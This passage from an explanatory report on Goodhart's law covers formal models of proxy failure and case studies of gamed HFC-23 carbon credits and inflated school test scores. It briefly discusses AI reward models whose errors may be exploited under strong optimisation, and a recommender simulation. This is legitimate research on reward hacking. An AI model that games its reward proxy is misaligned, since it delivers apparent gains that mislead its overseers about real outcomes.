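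His other objection is that compactness is too strong, because no goal with a worst possible value can satisfy it. Every feasible state is at least as good as that worst value, so the set of states at least that good is the whole feasible set, which is unbounded once we ignore the floors. If we rescale *x* + *y* to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which, compactness fails, although the agent still goes to the same corner and that corner is still worse than (3, 3). Since proxies can surely fail even when the goal has a worst possible value, compactness misses many of the relevant cases.

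Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that is best for the goal has at least one feature omitted from the proxy above its minimum. By the basic theorem, an agent that maximises the proxy then cannot reach any of these states. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy then leaves the regulator worse off than at the start.

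The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either start, because the best state includes 3.32 of *y*. Only the start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because the best the regulator can have with no *y* is 4.25, which is less than the 6 at that start but more than the 4 at the other. Actual Balance therefore separates the two starts correctly, which compactness does not.

Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. If we know that the agent will drive *y* to its floor, saying that every such state is worse than the present one is almost the same as saying that the agent will make things worse. The condition is still useful because it gives a regulator a specific question to ask in advance. For example, a sales manager who is thinking of rewarding calls can ask whether the company would be worse off than today if every call lasted only a second or two, however many there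 were. It plainly would, and she can tell without putting a number on the company's goals. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

A minimum standard for *y* would also help in this example. If the regulator could forbid *y* from falling below 2, the agent would stop at (4, 2), where the goal is 6. With a minimum of 3, the goal would be 6.58, almost the best possible. The regulator would not need to measure *y* precisely, but it would have to be able to tell when *y* fell below the minimum. It could also measure and pursue the goal directly, which would be worthwhile if doing so cost less than what Neth calls the ideal proxy loss, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4.

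Neth also notes that the proof of the basic theorem never uses the assumption that the proxy's features contribute to the goal. If the goal is *x* alone and the proxy is *y* alone, the agent still reduces *x* to its minimum, however strongly *x* and *y* were correlated beforehand. This version of the model is closer to the Hanoi rat bounty, where nobody wanted tails for their own sake.

### Rare but enormous errors

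The goal can also fall when agents sacrifice nothing but the measure is sometimes wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is an error unrelated to the goal. A regulator keeps only the options whose proxy exceeds some threshold, then raises the threshold. The effect on the goal depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how fast errors become rarer as they get larger.

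In a normal distribution, errors become rarer very quickly as they get larger. An error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two. In a power-law distribution, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same number, perhaps eight, so even very large errors have a real chance of occurring.

Suppose a company has 10,000 salespeople, and ten of them, at random, have faulty phones that log thousands of calls nobody made. If the company gives a bonus to the thousand people with the most calls, ten qualify because of the fault and the rest are mostly busy callers. If it gives a much larger bonus to only the top ten, all ten have faulty phones and their expected sales are just the company average, so the stricter selection does worse than the milder one. When such errors follow a power law, outliers like these occur at every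 scale.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed several combinations of goal and error. "Bounded" in the table means the goal lies between fixed limits, with every value equally likely.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the proxy among the selected options fades very slowly |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
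| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the goal's | The correlation among the selected options turns negative |

The differences come from how far options overshoot the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, while an option with a goal value of 1 needs only 9. With normal errors, the typical overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so the better option also tends to have the higher score. With exponential errors, the typical overshoot is the same for both, so the score is no guide to which is better. With power-law errors, the overshoot grows with the required error, so a higher score among the options that pass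 suggests a lower goal value. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's settings, the worse option would score 16.7 on average and the better one 16.

If the errors follow a power law, selecting on the proxy can lower the goal even when the two are highly correlated. For a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once the regulator keeps a smaller fraction of the options than the ratio of the spread of the errors to the spread of the goal. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14 percent. To select the top 1 percent safely, the regulator would need a correlation of 0.99995. The limit depends heavily on the assumed distributions. If goal and error are both normal, the corresponding formula puts the limit for a correlation of 0.99 at roughly one option in 50 billion. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, though a lighter one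 than the error's, selection did no harm until the regulator kept only about one option in four million.

Whether selecting by the proxy does harm also depends on the baseline. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post, proves that if the error is independent of the goal, selecting by the proxy is never worse on average than choosing at random. Heavy-tailed errors can wipe out everything the regulator gained by selecting, but they cannot take the goal below its starting level, so the company with the faulty phones ends up with ten average salespeople.

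In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested for heavy tails in the learned scores that developers use to train language models from human ratings. They found errors consistent with light tails, but warn that other sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats harm as the plausible default for general-purpose AI, arguing that errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. For the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested, the measurements are better evidence than this general argument, and they give some reason to check a measure's tails before assuming that raising it will cause harm.

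### Errors that depend on the goal

It is reasonable to assume that the proxy's error is independent of the goal when phones are faulty, but not when people game the measure, because gaming produces the largest errors where the goal is lowest. A salesperson who spends all day dialling and hanging up has an enormous call count but no sales, because the dialling leaves no time to sell. A villager who breeds rats full time delivers many tails and kills no rats in the city.

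El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as the regulator selects more strictly on the proxy. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the usual statistics would not reveal the problem. The goal falls because the error's tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, strict selection still raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because selecting by the proxy keeps raising the goal even though the proxy becomes uninformative among the selected options.

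In their formula for the normal case, the expected goal at a high threshold *m* is approximately *m* times the covariance of goal and proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the expected goal only when that covariance is negative, which means that the proxy was already negatively correlated with the goal before any selection. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and the covariance of goal and error is −1.5, the expected goal falls by about a quarter of a unit for each unit added to the threshold.

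In the other case the goal cannot fall below zero, and the error has a power-law tail whose large values occur mostly when the goal is near zero. Strict selection then drives the goal to its minimum, whereas with independent errors it only returned to the average. The effect of the tail is also reversed, so a lighter tail now lowers the expected goal further. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one tail and to an eighth with a lighter one, because in this construction a lighter tail means that a huge error can occur only if the goal is even closer to zero. A regulator therefore needs to know which options have large errors, as well as that such errors are rare.

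Heavy tails and dependence can both arise when a system reacts to whatever is optimising it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose stated preferences drift towards the content that an algorithm has already shown. The designers' measure underestimated this drift, giving the user's own taste the weight of 50 past items when the true weight was 5. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the user's real satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version best for the user scored 56,539 on real satisfaction. The version that did best on the designers' measure scored 986, less than 2 percent of that. They present the simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems, but it makes the idea of complexity more concrete, since the routes that the measure missed all ran through the user's response to the algorithm.

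### How strongly to reward a flawed proxy

The analysis so far assumes that the agent pursues the proxy as far as possible. Most regulators can decide how much the proxy is worth to the agent, and economists treat that as the main choice. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews this work as "get what you pay for" problems. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion, the extent to which it rewards the wrong mix of actions, and its risk, the amount of noise in it.

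In a simplified version of the model, an agent can put effort into two actions. Effort on each costs the agent half the square of the effort, so each additional hour is harder than the last. The regulator pays a rate *b* for each unit of the proxy. If the proxy counts an action, the agent works at it until the marginal cost of effort equals the pay rate, which happens when effort equals *b*. The regulator also has to cover the cost of the agent's effort, since otherwise the agent would take another job.

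Suppose only one of the actions serves the goal.

- If the proxy counts only that action, the regulator gains *b* and pays *b*²/2 for effort. The best rate is 1, and the net gain is 1/2.
- If the proxy counts the useless action as well, the agent does equal amounts of both. The regulator still gains *b* but now pays *b*². The best rate is 1/2, and the net gain is 1/4.
- If the other action harms the goal as much as the useful one helps, the two effects cancel and the regulator pays *b*² for nothing. The best rate is 0.

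By the same reasoning, if the vector *f* lists the actions' effects on the goal and the vector *g* lists their effects on the proxy, the best rate is the length of *f* divided by the length of *g*, times the cosine of the angle between them. The net gain is the gain from a perfect measure times the square of that cosine. The gain is halved in the example with the useless action, where the vectors are 45 degrees apart, and falls to zero in the one with the harmful action, where they are at a right angle.

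For intermediate cases, let the proxy count both actions equally and vary what the second one does to the goal.

| Effect of the second action on the goal | Angle between proxy and goal | Best rate | Net gain at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 45° | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −1/2 | 72° | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| −1 | 90° | 0 | 0 |

In this model, the goal falls only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees, but a regulator can lose out at much smaller angles because it pays for wasted effort. With a useless second action and a rate of 1, the agent produces one unit of the goal and the regulator spends one unit on effort. The regulator therefore gains nothing, which someone who checked only whether the goal had risen would miss.

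If the agent dislikes risk and luck affects the proxy, the regulator has to pay extra for the uncertainty, which lowers the best rate further. Noise alone never reduces that rate to zero, but distortion does when the angle reaches 90 degrees, even if the measure is perfectly precise.

The angle can also be used to work out whether complexity matters. If one action is useful and nine are useless, and the proxy counts all ten equally, the best rate drops to 1/10, and so does the share of the possible gain that the regulator can get. If half of the actions serve the goal, the best rate is 1/2, whether there are two actions, ten or a thousand. In this model, the number of routes makes no difference by itself. The proxy gets worse only if bypass routes multiply faster than shared ones, which John and colleagues' argument also requires.

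This version assumes that effort on one action doesn't make the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose tasks compete for their time, such as producing goods and maintaining the machines. A worker who would happily work forty hours a week for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how she divides them, may well split her time as the employer asks. But if the employer pays her even a cent per item, she has a reason to spend all forty hours on production and none on maintenance. A fixed wage can then be better than any bonus. This result is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and it shows that small stakes are not always safe. It also suggests giving the tasks to different people, so that a reward for one doesn't draw effort from the other.

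Another remedy is to choose agents who care about what the proxy omits. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) consider a company that wants both profits, which are easy to measure, and social impact, which is not. They show that a manager biased towards impact may be better than one who weighs the two exactly as the investors do, because the company can then tie her pay strongly to profits without causing her to neglect social impact. The same logic underlies John and colleagues' suggestion that an agent's own motives keep the proxy tied to the goal.

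### Time, new routes and revised proxies

Most of these results describe where a process ends, but regulators usually care about the next few years. Neth points out that the theorem on omitted features does not show how quickly the agent reaches the floor. Two schemes can satisfy Actual Balance even if one does good for a decade and the other does harm from the first day. The tail results likewise describe what happens as selection gets ever stricter, and Baker's agent adjusts to a new rate immediately. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance and concludes that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. This conclusion is less compelling for a rat bounty or a sales bonus, because the regulator can abandon either one after a bad year.

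The models also fix the features, options and actions before the agent does anything. A newly discovered route to the proxy, such as rat farming in Hanoi, can turn a good scheme into a bad one. In the model with two actions, suppose the regulator believes that the proxy counts only useful work and sets the rate at 1. If the agent then finds a useless action that the proxy counts just as much, the net gain drops from 1/2 to zero, although the regulator has changed nothing and the goal is no lower than before. None of the models predicts when agents will make such a discovery.

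Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the regulator to respond. If the agent can hold every omitted feature constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in the goal. If it can't, the regulator can replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. So they assume an agent that wastes nothing. The regulator can then improve the outcome by always rewarding the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use, as long as it revises the proxy before the agent has changed too much. In Neth's example, once the agent has reached (4, 2), another unit of *y* takes about a quarter of the resources that another unit of *x* does, so the regulator should start rewarding *y*. By switching back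 and forth, it can approach the best state.

Neth objects that this requires the regulator to measure every feature at some point and to know how much each contributes to the goal. Regulators use proxies because they cannot do that. He suggests the more modest rule of pursuing the proxy until the goal begins to fall, then stopping. In his example the agent would stop at 6.58, close to the best possible. The regulator needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be difficult. The damage may show up years later, or the goal may be falling for some other reason while the scheme is helping.

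Agents may also anticipate the regulator's next move, and Neth notes that his model leaves out strategic interaction. A villager outside Hanoi deciding whether to build a pen for breeding rats had to guess how long the bounty would last. If the city had been known for changing its rules every month, both the pen and a good set of traps would have been poor investments.

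## Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that earned carbon credits for burning HFC-23, a waste gas, had to report how much of it they made as well as how much they burned, whereas Hanoi's officials counted rat tails without knowing where the tails came from. The rules also cut off some factories' credits for months at a time, which let researchers compare the same plant with and without the reward.

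HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a chemical used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and as a raw material for plastics such as PTFE. One tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, according to the estimate the Kyoto Protocol used. HFC-23 isn't toxic, so most factories in developing countries let it escape.

The Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. The projects sold the credits to governments and companies in industrialised countries, which could then emit one tonne above their limits for each credit. The trade left global emissions unchanged if the cut was real, but raised them if it wasn't. The regulator was the CDM's Executive Board, the agents were the factories, the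 proxy was the credited quantity of HFC-23 destroyed, and the goal was a real cut in emissions for every credit.

### What the waste was worth

The secretariat of the UN climate convention worked through the economics in UNFCCC's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005):

- Each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with about 29 kilograms of HFC-23.
- Destroying that waste earns about 335 credits, which fetch $1,675 at $5 each.
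- Destruction costs $4 to $6 per kilogram of HFC-23, so at most about $175.
- The factory therefore keeps $1,500, or $1.50 for every kilogram of HCFC-22 it makes.

HCFC-22 sold for $1 to $2 a kilogram. At $10 a credit, the net income from destroying the waste HFC-23 rises to about $3.17 per kilogram of HCFC-22, well above the price of the product. Credit prices later peaked above €24, in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

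By the same figures, a factory could profit from running its process badly. Suppose it makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and lets its waste rate, the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22, rise from 2 to 3 percent. The extra 100 tonnes of waste bring in 1.17 million credits, worth $11.7 million at $10 each, and cost $600,000 to burn. The HCFC-22 the factory could have made from the same materials would have sold for a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Without credits, factories have a reason to keep the waste rate low, because HFC-23 uses up fluorine they have paid for, but the credits gave them a stronger reason to raise it.

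China, where most of the projects were, took 65 percent of the credit revenue in tax. At $10 a credit, a factory would still have kept about $1 per kilogram of HCFC-22 after tax and the cost of destruction.

### Routes to more credits

| Action | Credits | Real cut in emissions | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning HFC-23 that would have escaped | More | Yes | Shared |
| Making extra HCFC-22 for the sake of its waste | More | None | Bypass |
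| Running the process so that it yields more waste | More | None | Bypass |
| Tuning the process to yield less waste | Fewer | Yes | Unmeasured |

Extra waste gas does no direct harm if the factory burns all of it, but it does harm when someone buys the resulting credit and emits a tonne of greenhouse gas that no real cut offsets. A factory that prevented the gas from forming (the last row) lost income by doing so, which is worse than the work simply going unmeasured.

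The board anticipated both bypass routes. In September 2004, before it had registered any HFC-23 project, it put the crediting method on hold. It then restricted the method to existing plants and set two limits for each plant. A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual total between 2000 and 2004. The credited waste rate could not exceed the plant's lowest annual rate in those years, or 3 percent if that was lower.

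The limits gave factories another way to cheat. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that officials announced the programme in 2003 but set the limits using data through 2004. Managers could therefore raise output or waste in the last year or so to get a higher limit. The paper cites earlier research by Michael Wara as evidence that some did.

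### The same plants with and without credits

Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market specialist, studied the plants' own data in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) and found that the plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. The campaign group CDM Watch made the same comparison plant by plant in *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), when it asked the UN to change the rules. Its analysis covers 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports, in which plants reported their output and waste to receive credits.

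Once a plant reached its output limit for the year, it could earn no more credits until the next crediting year began. Two plants reached the limit so early that they could earn no credits for an entire monitoring period, however much waste they produced.

One of them was the Changshu Haike plant in China. Its waste rate was between 1.64 and 1.87 percent from 2002 to 2004, and it stayed above the plant's limit when credits were available. It averaged 1.1 percent from December 2008 to April 2009, when credits were unavailable. The other plant, Quimobásicos in Mexico, also ran well below its limit when it could not earn credits. If Changshu Haike would have run at 1.1 percent without credits, about a third of the credits it could earn at a limit of 1.64 percent were for burning gas it did not need to make.

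This is much closer to an experiment than anything from Hanoi, because the site and the product stayed the same while the reward stopped. But the evidence comes from only one uncredited period at each of two plants, and both periods came late in a crediting year, after heavy production. *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the UN's technical advisers on crediting rules, lists other reasons for waste rates to vary, including how hard a plant is running and the type and age of its catalyst. The panel found that Changshu Haike's output was in its usual range during the five months, which makes workload an unlikely explanation. A fresh catalyst could explain the fall at one plant, but it would be quite a coincidence if both plants had changed theirs just as the credits ran out.

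Evidence from the credited periods supports the same conclusion. Eleven projects kept their waste rates at or just above their limits, although most plants' rates had varied much more before the scheme. A manager who wanted as many credits as possible would have aimed for that level, because waste above the limit earned nothing. Each limit reflected the plant's best recent year, so a plant run honestly would usually have exceeded it too, but probably not by so little or so consistently. Another plant's rate started below its limit, then rose above it and stayed there. Rates at three others moved above and below their limits, which suggests that their operators either hadn't noticed the opportunity or chose not to take it.

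Plants also adjusted their output. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve that stopped production when they reached the output limit. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it hit its limit, shut down in April 2008 and started again on May 1, the first day of its new crediting year. Maintenance could explain the timing of the shutdowns, because plants have to close for it and the weeks without credits were the cheapest time to do so. It doesn't explain why so many plants' annual output came to almost exactly the credited amount.

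The effect of the extra HCFC-22 on emissions is harder to determine. In its follow-up note *REV0186* (2010), CDM Watch thought it unlikely that factories released the gas, because they could sell it, and more likely that it displaced HCFC-22 from other factories. If those factories were in industrialised countries, where most plants already destroyed much of their HFC-23, the credits rewarded a cut that had largely happened already. If they were newer plants in developing countries, the effect depended on which plants had the higher waste rate, and the estimates for plants outside the scheme were too uncertain to show this.

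### Russia after the limits came off

Russia earned credits through Joint Implementation, a sister scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. Two chemical sites, in Perm and the Kirov region, had projects to burn HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises a plant-level study of these projects by Schneider and Kollmuss from the same year.

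For 2008 and 2009, two of the three projects used the CDM's method, including its limits. In June 2011 they switched to a calculation without limits and backdated it to January 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10, far above the cost of burning the gas. In the second quarter of 2011, waste generation jumped to levels that neither site had recorded or forecast, and it stayed high. The third project, approved in 2011 or 2012 with credits backdated to 2008, never had limits, and its waste also rose well above earlier levels once the project began.

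Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of all credits issued for periods without limits. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates, not higher output, so higher demand for the products would not explain it. The timing also suggests that the operators were responsible. The new rules applied retroactively from January 2010, but the jump came only once operators could respond by producing more waste.

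Plants in China and Mexico stopped earning credits for a time. Plants in Russia earned credits before and after the change, but extra waste earned credits only after it. In both cases, the waste rate was higher when an additional tonne of waste earned credits.

Some of the increase reported in Russia may not have happened. Kollmuss and colleagues found periods in which one or both of the first two projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, and the auditor, Bureau Veritas, had not objected. The original project documents stated that the sites burned some HFC-23 before the scheme, but the revised documents stated that they did not. A different auditing firm had confirmed each version. Whether the plants made the extra gas or only reported it, the credits for it did not represent a real cut in emissions.

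Kollmuss acknowledged in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that she and Schneider could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation. But proxy failure doesn't require fraud, only that waste rose because the reward rose. The timing at several plants and for two gases supports that.

### The case for the credits

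The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, published a defence of the CDM's method in 2010. In reply, the campaign group EIA (2010) accused the Bank of dismissing all the evidence from the plants.

Munnings and colleagues later made a more substantial case, accepting that some credits did not represent real cuts but arguing that critics overlook real cuts that earned no credits. Demand for HCFC-22 grew, so plants would probably have expanded without the scheme, but the limits on credits stayed at the levels of the early 2000s. Plants that burned all of their waste therefore received credits for only part of it. In the most plausible of their scenarios for 12 projects, the credits covered 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that would never have escaped, while the plants destroyed 5,941 tonnes for which they received no credit, so the two errors almost exactly cancel.

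The cancellation depends on the scenario. Across the scenarios that allow for perverse incentives, the net effect ranges from an increase of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a decrease of 503 million. The central scenario assumes that each plant's emissions would have grown by 4.6 percent a year from 2002 to 2007 and then stayed level. Nobody could observe this path, and the uncredited months at Changshu Haike suggest that it may be too high for some plants, since the waste rate there was about 40 percent lower than in 2002. CDM Watch also found signs that some plants released the waste above their limits instead of burning it. Any that did so were not making uncredited cuts.

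Even if the totals did balance, factories would still have produced waste to earn credits. The plant data are much stronger evidence of this than of overall harm. The defence also barely applies to the Russian projects, which had no limits that would have made them burn waste without credit.

### Lower limits and a ban

By June 2010, HFC-23 projects accounted for 52 percent of all CDM credits. CDM Watch (2011) reported that the board suspended the crediting method that year and that its advisers proposed cutting the highest waste rate eligible for credits from 3 percent to 1.4 or 1 percent. CDM Watch had asked for 0.2 percent. The table shows the value of the credits allowed under each limit at $10 a credit, before subtracting the cost of destruction.

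| Highest credited waste rate | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Revenue per tonne of HCFC-22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | $3,510 |
| 1.4% | 164 | $1,640 |
| 1% | 117 | $1,170 |
| 0.2% | 23 | $234 |

A limit of 1 percent is below any waste rate that the plants had reported, so a plant would gain nothing by raising its rate. But every extra tonne of HCFC-22 would still earn $1,170 in credits, roughly as much as the product itself might sell for. Only the lowest limit also removes most of the reason to overproduce. CDM Watch estimated that burning the gas would still be profitable at that level, because plants had already recovered the cost of their incinerators. This illustrates the earlier result that the best reward rate falls when agents can collect the reward without serving the goal.

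The board chose 1 percent for the revised method. Each project kept its existing rules until its crediting period ended, usually after seven years, so the change came slowly. New Zealand banned HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system in December 2012, and the European Union barred companies in its own system from using them after April 2013.

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that the underlying problem was that the board could not credibly threaten to withhold credits, which lower limits did not fix. Suppose a company can build a plant that emits 100 units, or 20 with an incinerator, and that it would otherwise invest in something that emits 10. The board would prefer that the company never built the plant. Once the plant is running, though, the board has to choose between emissions of 100 and 20, so it grants the credits. The company expects this and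 builds the plant. In Calel's model the board already has all the information it needs, so better information would not help. He recommended either finding a way to make refusals binding or paying for destruction directly through an international fund.

Events partly contradict Calel. The board had already excluded new plants and kept to that rule, and the European Union refused the credits. But the drawback he described was real, because a factory that loses its credits has no financial reason to keep its incinerator running. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM plants would release about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they stopped burning their waste.

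Paying factories directly to destroy HFC-23 would have been far cheaper. HFC-23 projects had received 540 million credits by 2015, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At $10 each, the credits were worth $5.4 billion. Destroying the gas they covered would have cost about $275 million at the UNFCCC's upper estimate of 51 cents per tonne. A fund that covered only the cost of destruction would also have given factories no reason to make more waste, though some government would have had to pay for it without getting credits in return.

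### HFC-23 in the air since the credits ended

China and India, which made about three quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, set out their own programmes to cut HFC-23 from 2015. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that these programmes should have reduced global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions instead rose, reaching a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

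Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. Adam, Western and colleagues, in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,000 tonnes in 2023, still equivalent to roughly 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Measured emissions in 2023 exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, according to the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), so most of the HFC-23 emitted that year was missing from official reports. McKenna and Pike (2025), in *Nations Still Emit Banned Climate Pollutant HFC-23 at High Levels. Now What?*, describe a study that traced 40 percent of emissions to eastern China.

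These figures don't show that emissions rose because the payments ended. HCFC-22 production had been growing for years, and plants built after the early 2000s, which could never earn CDM credits, may account for many of today's emissions. Researchers would need data from the formerly credited plants to know whether those plants turned off their incinerators.

The atmospheric record is what this report calls an audit measure, a second measure of the goal that carries no rewards. A factory can misreport how much gas it burned, but it can change the concentration at a distant monitoring station only by changing its emissions. Estimates based on these measurements still have errors. For 2007 and 2008, one research team put global emissions at about 10,000 tonnes a year and another at 13,500, which changes the estimated waste rate of plants outside the CDM from about 2.9 to 3.7 percent. An error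 of that size is much too small to explain the gap in 2023.

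## High-stakes school tests

Air samples can expose a false report about HFC-23 because they detect the gas itself. Researchers can't measure learning that directly, so when they doubt a test score, they usually give pupils another test. Since the late 1980s they have compared scores on American school tests that carry consequences with scores on tests of the same subjects that carry few or none. Some of the largest reported gains were mostly specific to one test, but schools under pressure also produced real gains, mainly in maths.

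John and colleagues include education among their examples. The goal is knowledge and skills, the proxy is test scores or grades, the agents are teachers and schools, and the regulator is the government or whoever funds the schools. Pupils are agents too when a low score means repeating a year, as it did in Chicago.

### A test as a sample of a subject

People judge how well pupils know maths in general from their answers to a few dozen test questions. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters can represent a whole country, but not if one party finds out who they are and campaigns only to them.

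Suppose a year of maths consists of 200 skills, of which the test covers 40. Pupils know 120 of the 200, including 24 of the tested 40, so their score of 60 percent matches the share of all the skills they know. Their teacher then works out from old papers which 40 skills come up. She shifts teaching time to them from the other 160 until her pupils know 36 of the tested skills but only 84 of the rest. They still know 120 skills, but their score has risen to 90 percent. A new test that drew 40 skills at random from all 200 would again give about 60 percent. If the teacher had neglected the untested skills a little more, her pupils would have known less maths than before and still scored higher.

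The education researcher Daniel Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that scores inflate even on a test of the right material if teachers neglect other material that matters. Some of the worst inflation he knew of was on a Kentucky test based on the state's own standards. He added that teachers can prepare pupils this way only if they can predict something about the next test, such as its content, format or scoring, and that they usually can.

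Schools have several ways to raise a score, and a second test does not detect them all equally well.

| What a school does | Effect on learning | Does the gain show up on a second test? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the whole subject better | More | Yes | Shared |
| Moves time to tested topics | More of some topics, less of others | Partly | Mixed |
| Coaches pupils on question formats | Little | Only if the formats match | Mostly bypass |
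| Keeps weak pupils out of the test | None directly | Yes, misleadingly, if they miss both tests | Bypass |
| Alters answer sheets | None | No | Bypass |

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, also classify test preparation by its likely effect on whether score gains are meaningful. They argue that the traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging such gains. A common check is whether pupils who do well on one test also do well on another, but if coaching adds ten points to everybody's score, the ranking of pupils stays the same and the test still passes this check.

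An audit for score inflation has to compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains on a second test of the same subject, one that teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for. Pupils also have to try about as hard on both, which is difficult to arrange when only one counts. Even without coaching, a gain on one test will rarely carry over in full, because no two tests cover exactly the same skills. A slightly smaller gain on the second test is therefore weak evidence of inflation, while no gain at all is much stronger evidence.

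### A district that changed its test

In the late 1980s John Cannell reported that almost every state, and most school districts, described their pupils as above the national average. This can happen honestly if achievement is rising, because test publishers compare each year's pupils with a sample who took the test years earlier. But Cannell's finding gave people a reason to doubt the scores.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for score inflation in a large, poor, unnamed city district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, and then it switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published each school's median score as a grade equivalent, in which 3.7 is the national average for third graders in spring and each extra 0.1 is one month of schooling.

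In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in maths.

| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |
| 1990 | The same Test C results, using newer norms | 3.7 |

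Scores fell by more than five months when the district changed tests. Part of that drop came from Test B's more recent norms, which compared pupils with a stronger national sample. By the researchers' conversion, newer norms lower a Test C score by only a month or two, so most of the drop probably came from the switch to an unfamiliar test. Scores then recovered as teachers got used to Test B, while performance on Test C declined.

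The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the recovery was learning. The median school scored 3.7 on Test B when it was new, and the same on Test C three years later, when teachers had stopped preparing students for Test C. Both sets of norms date from about the same time, so the six months of progress on Test B between 1987 and 1990 seem to have been almost entirely specific to that test. This estimate treats two different tests as interchangeable, so it could easily be off by a month or two.

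Pupils might have done badly on Test C because it didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same content and format, a few weeks after the official test. The results were within one month or two percentile points of the official ones, so pupils were evidently willing to try. The official scores were probably inflated because teachers had prepared pupils for the kind of question on Test B. If teachers had instead drilled the exact questions or altered answer sheets on a large scale, scores on the parallel form should have dropped too, unless the extra practice made up for it.

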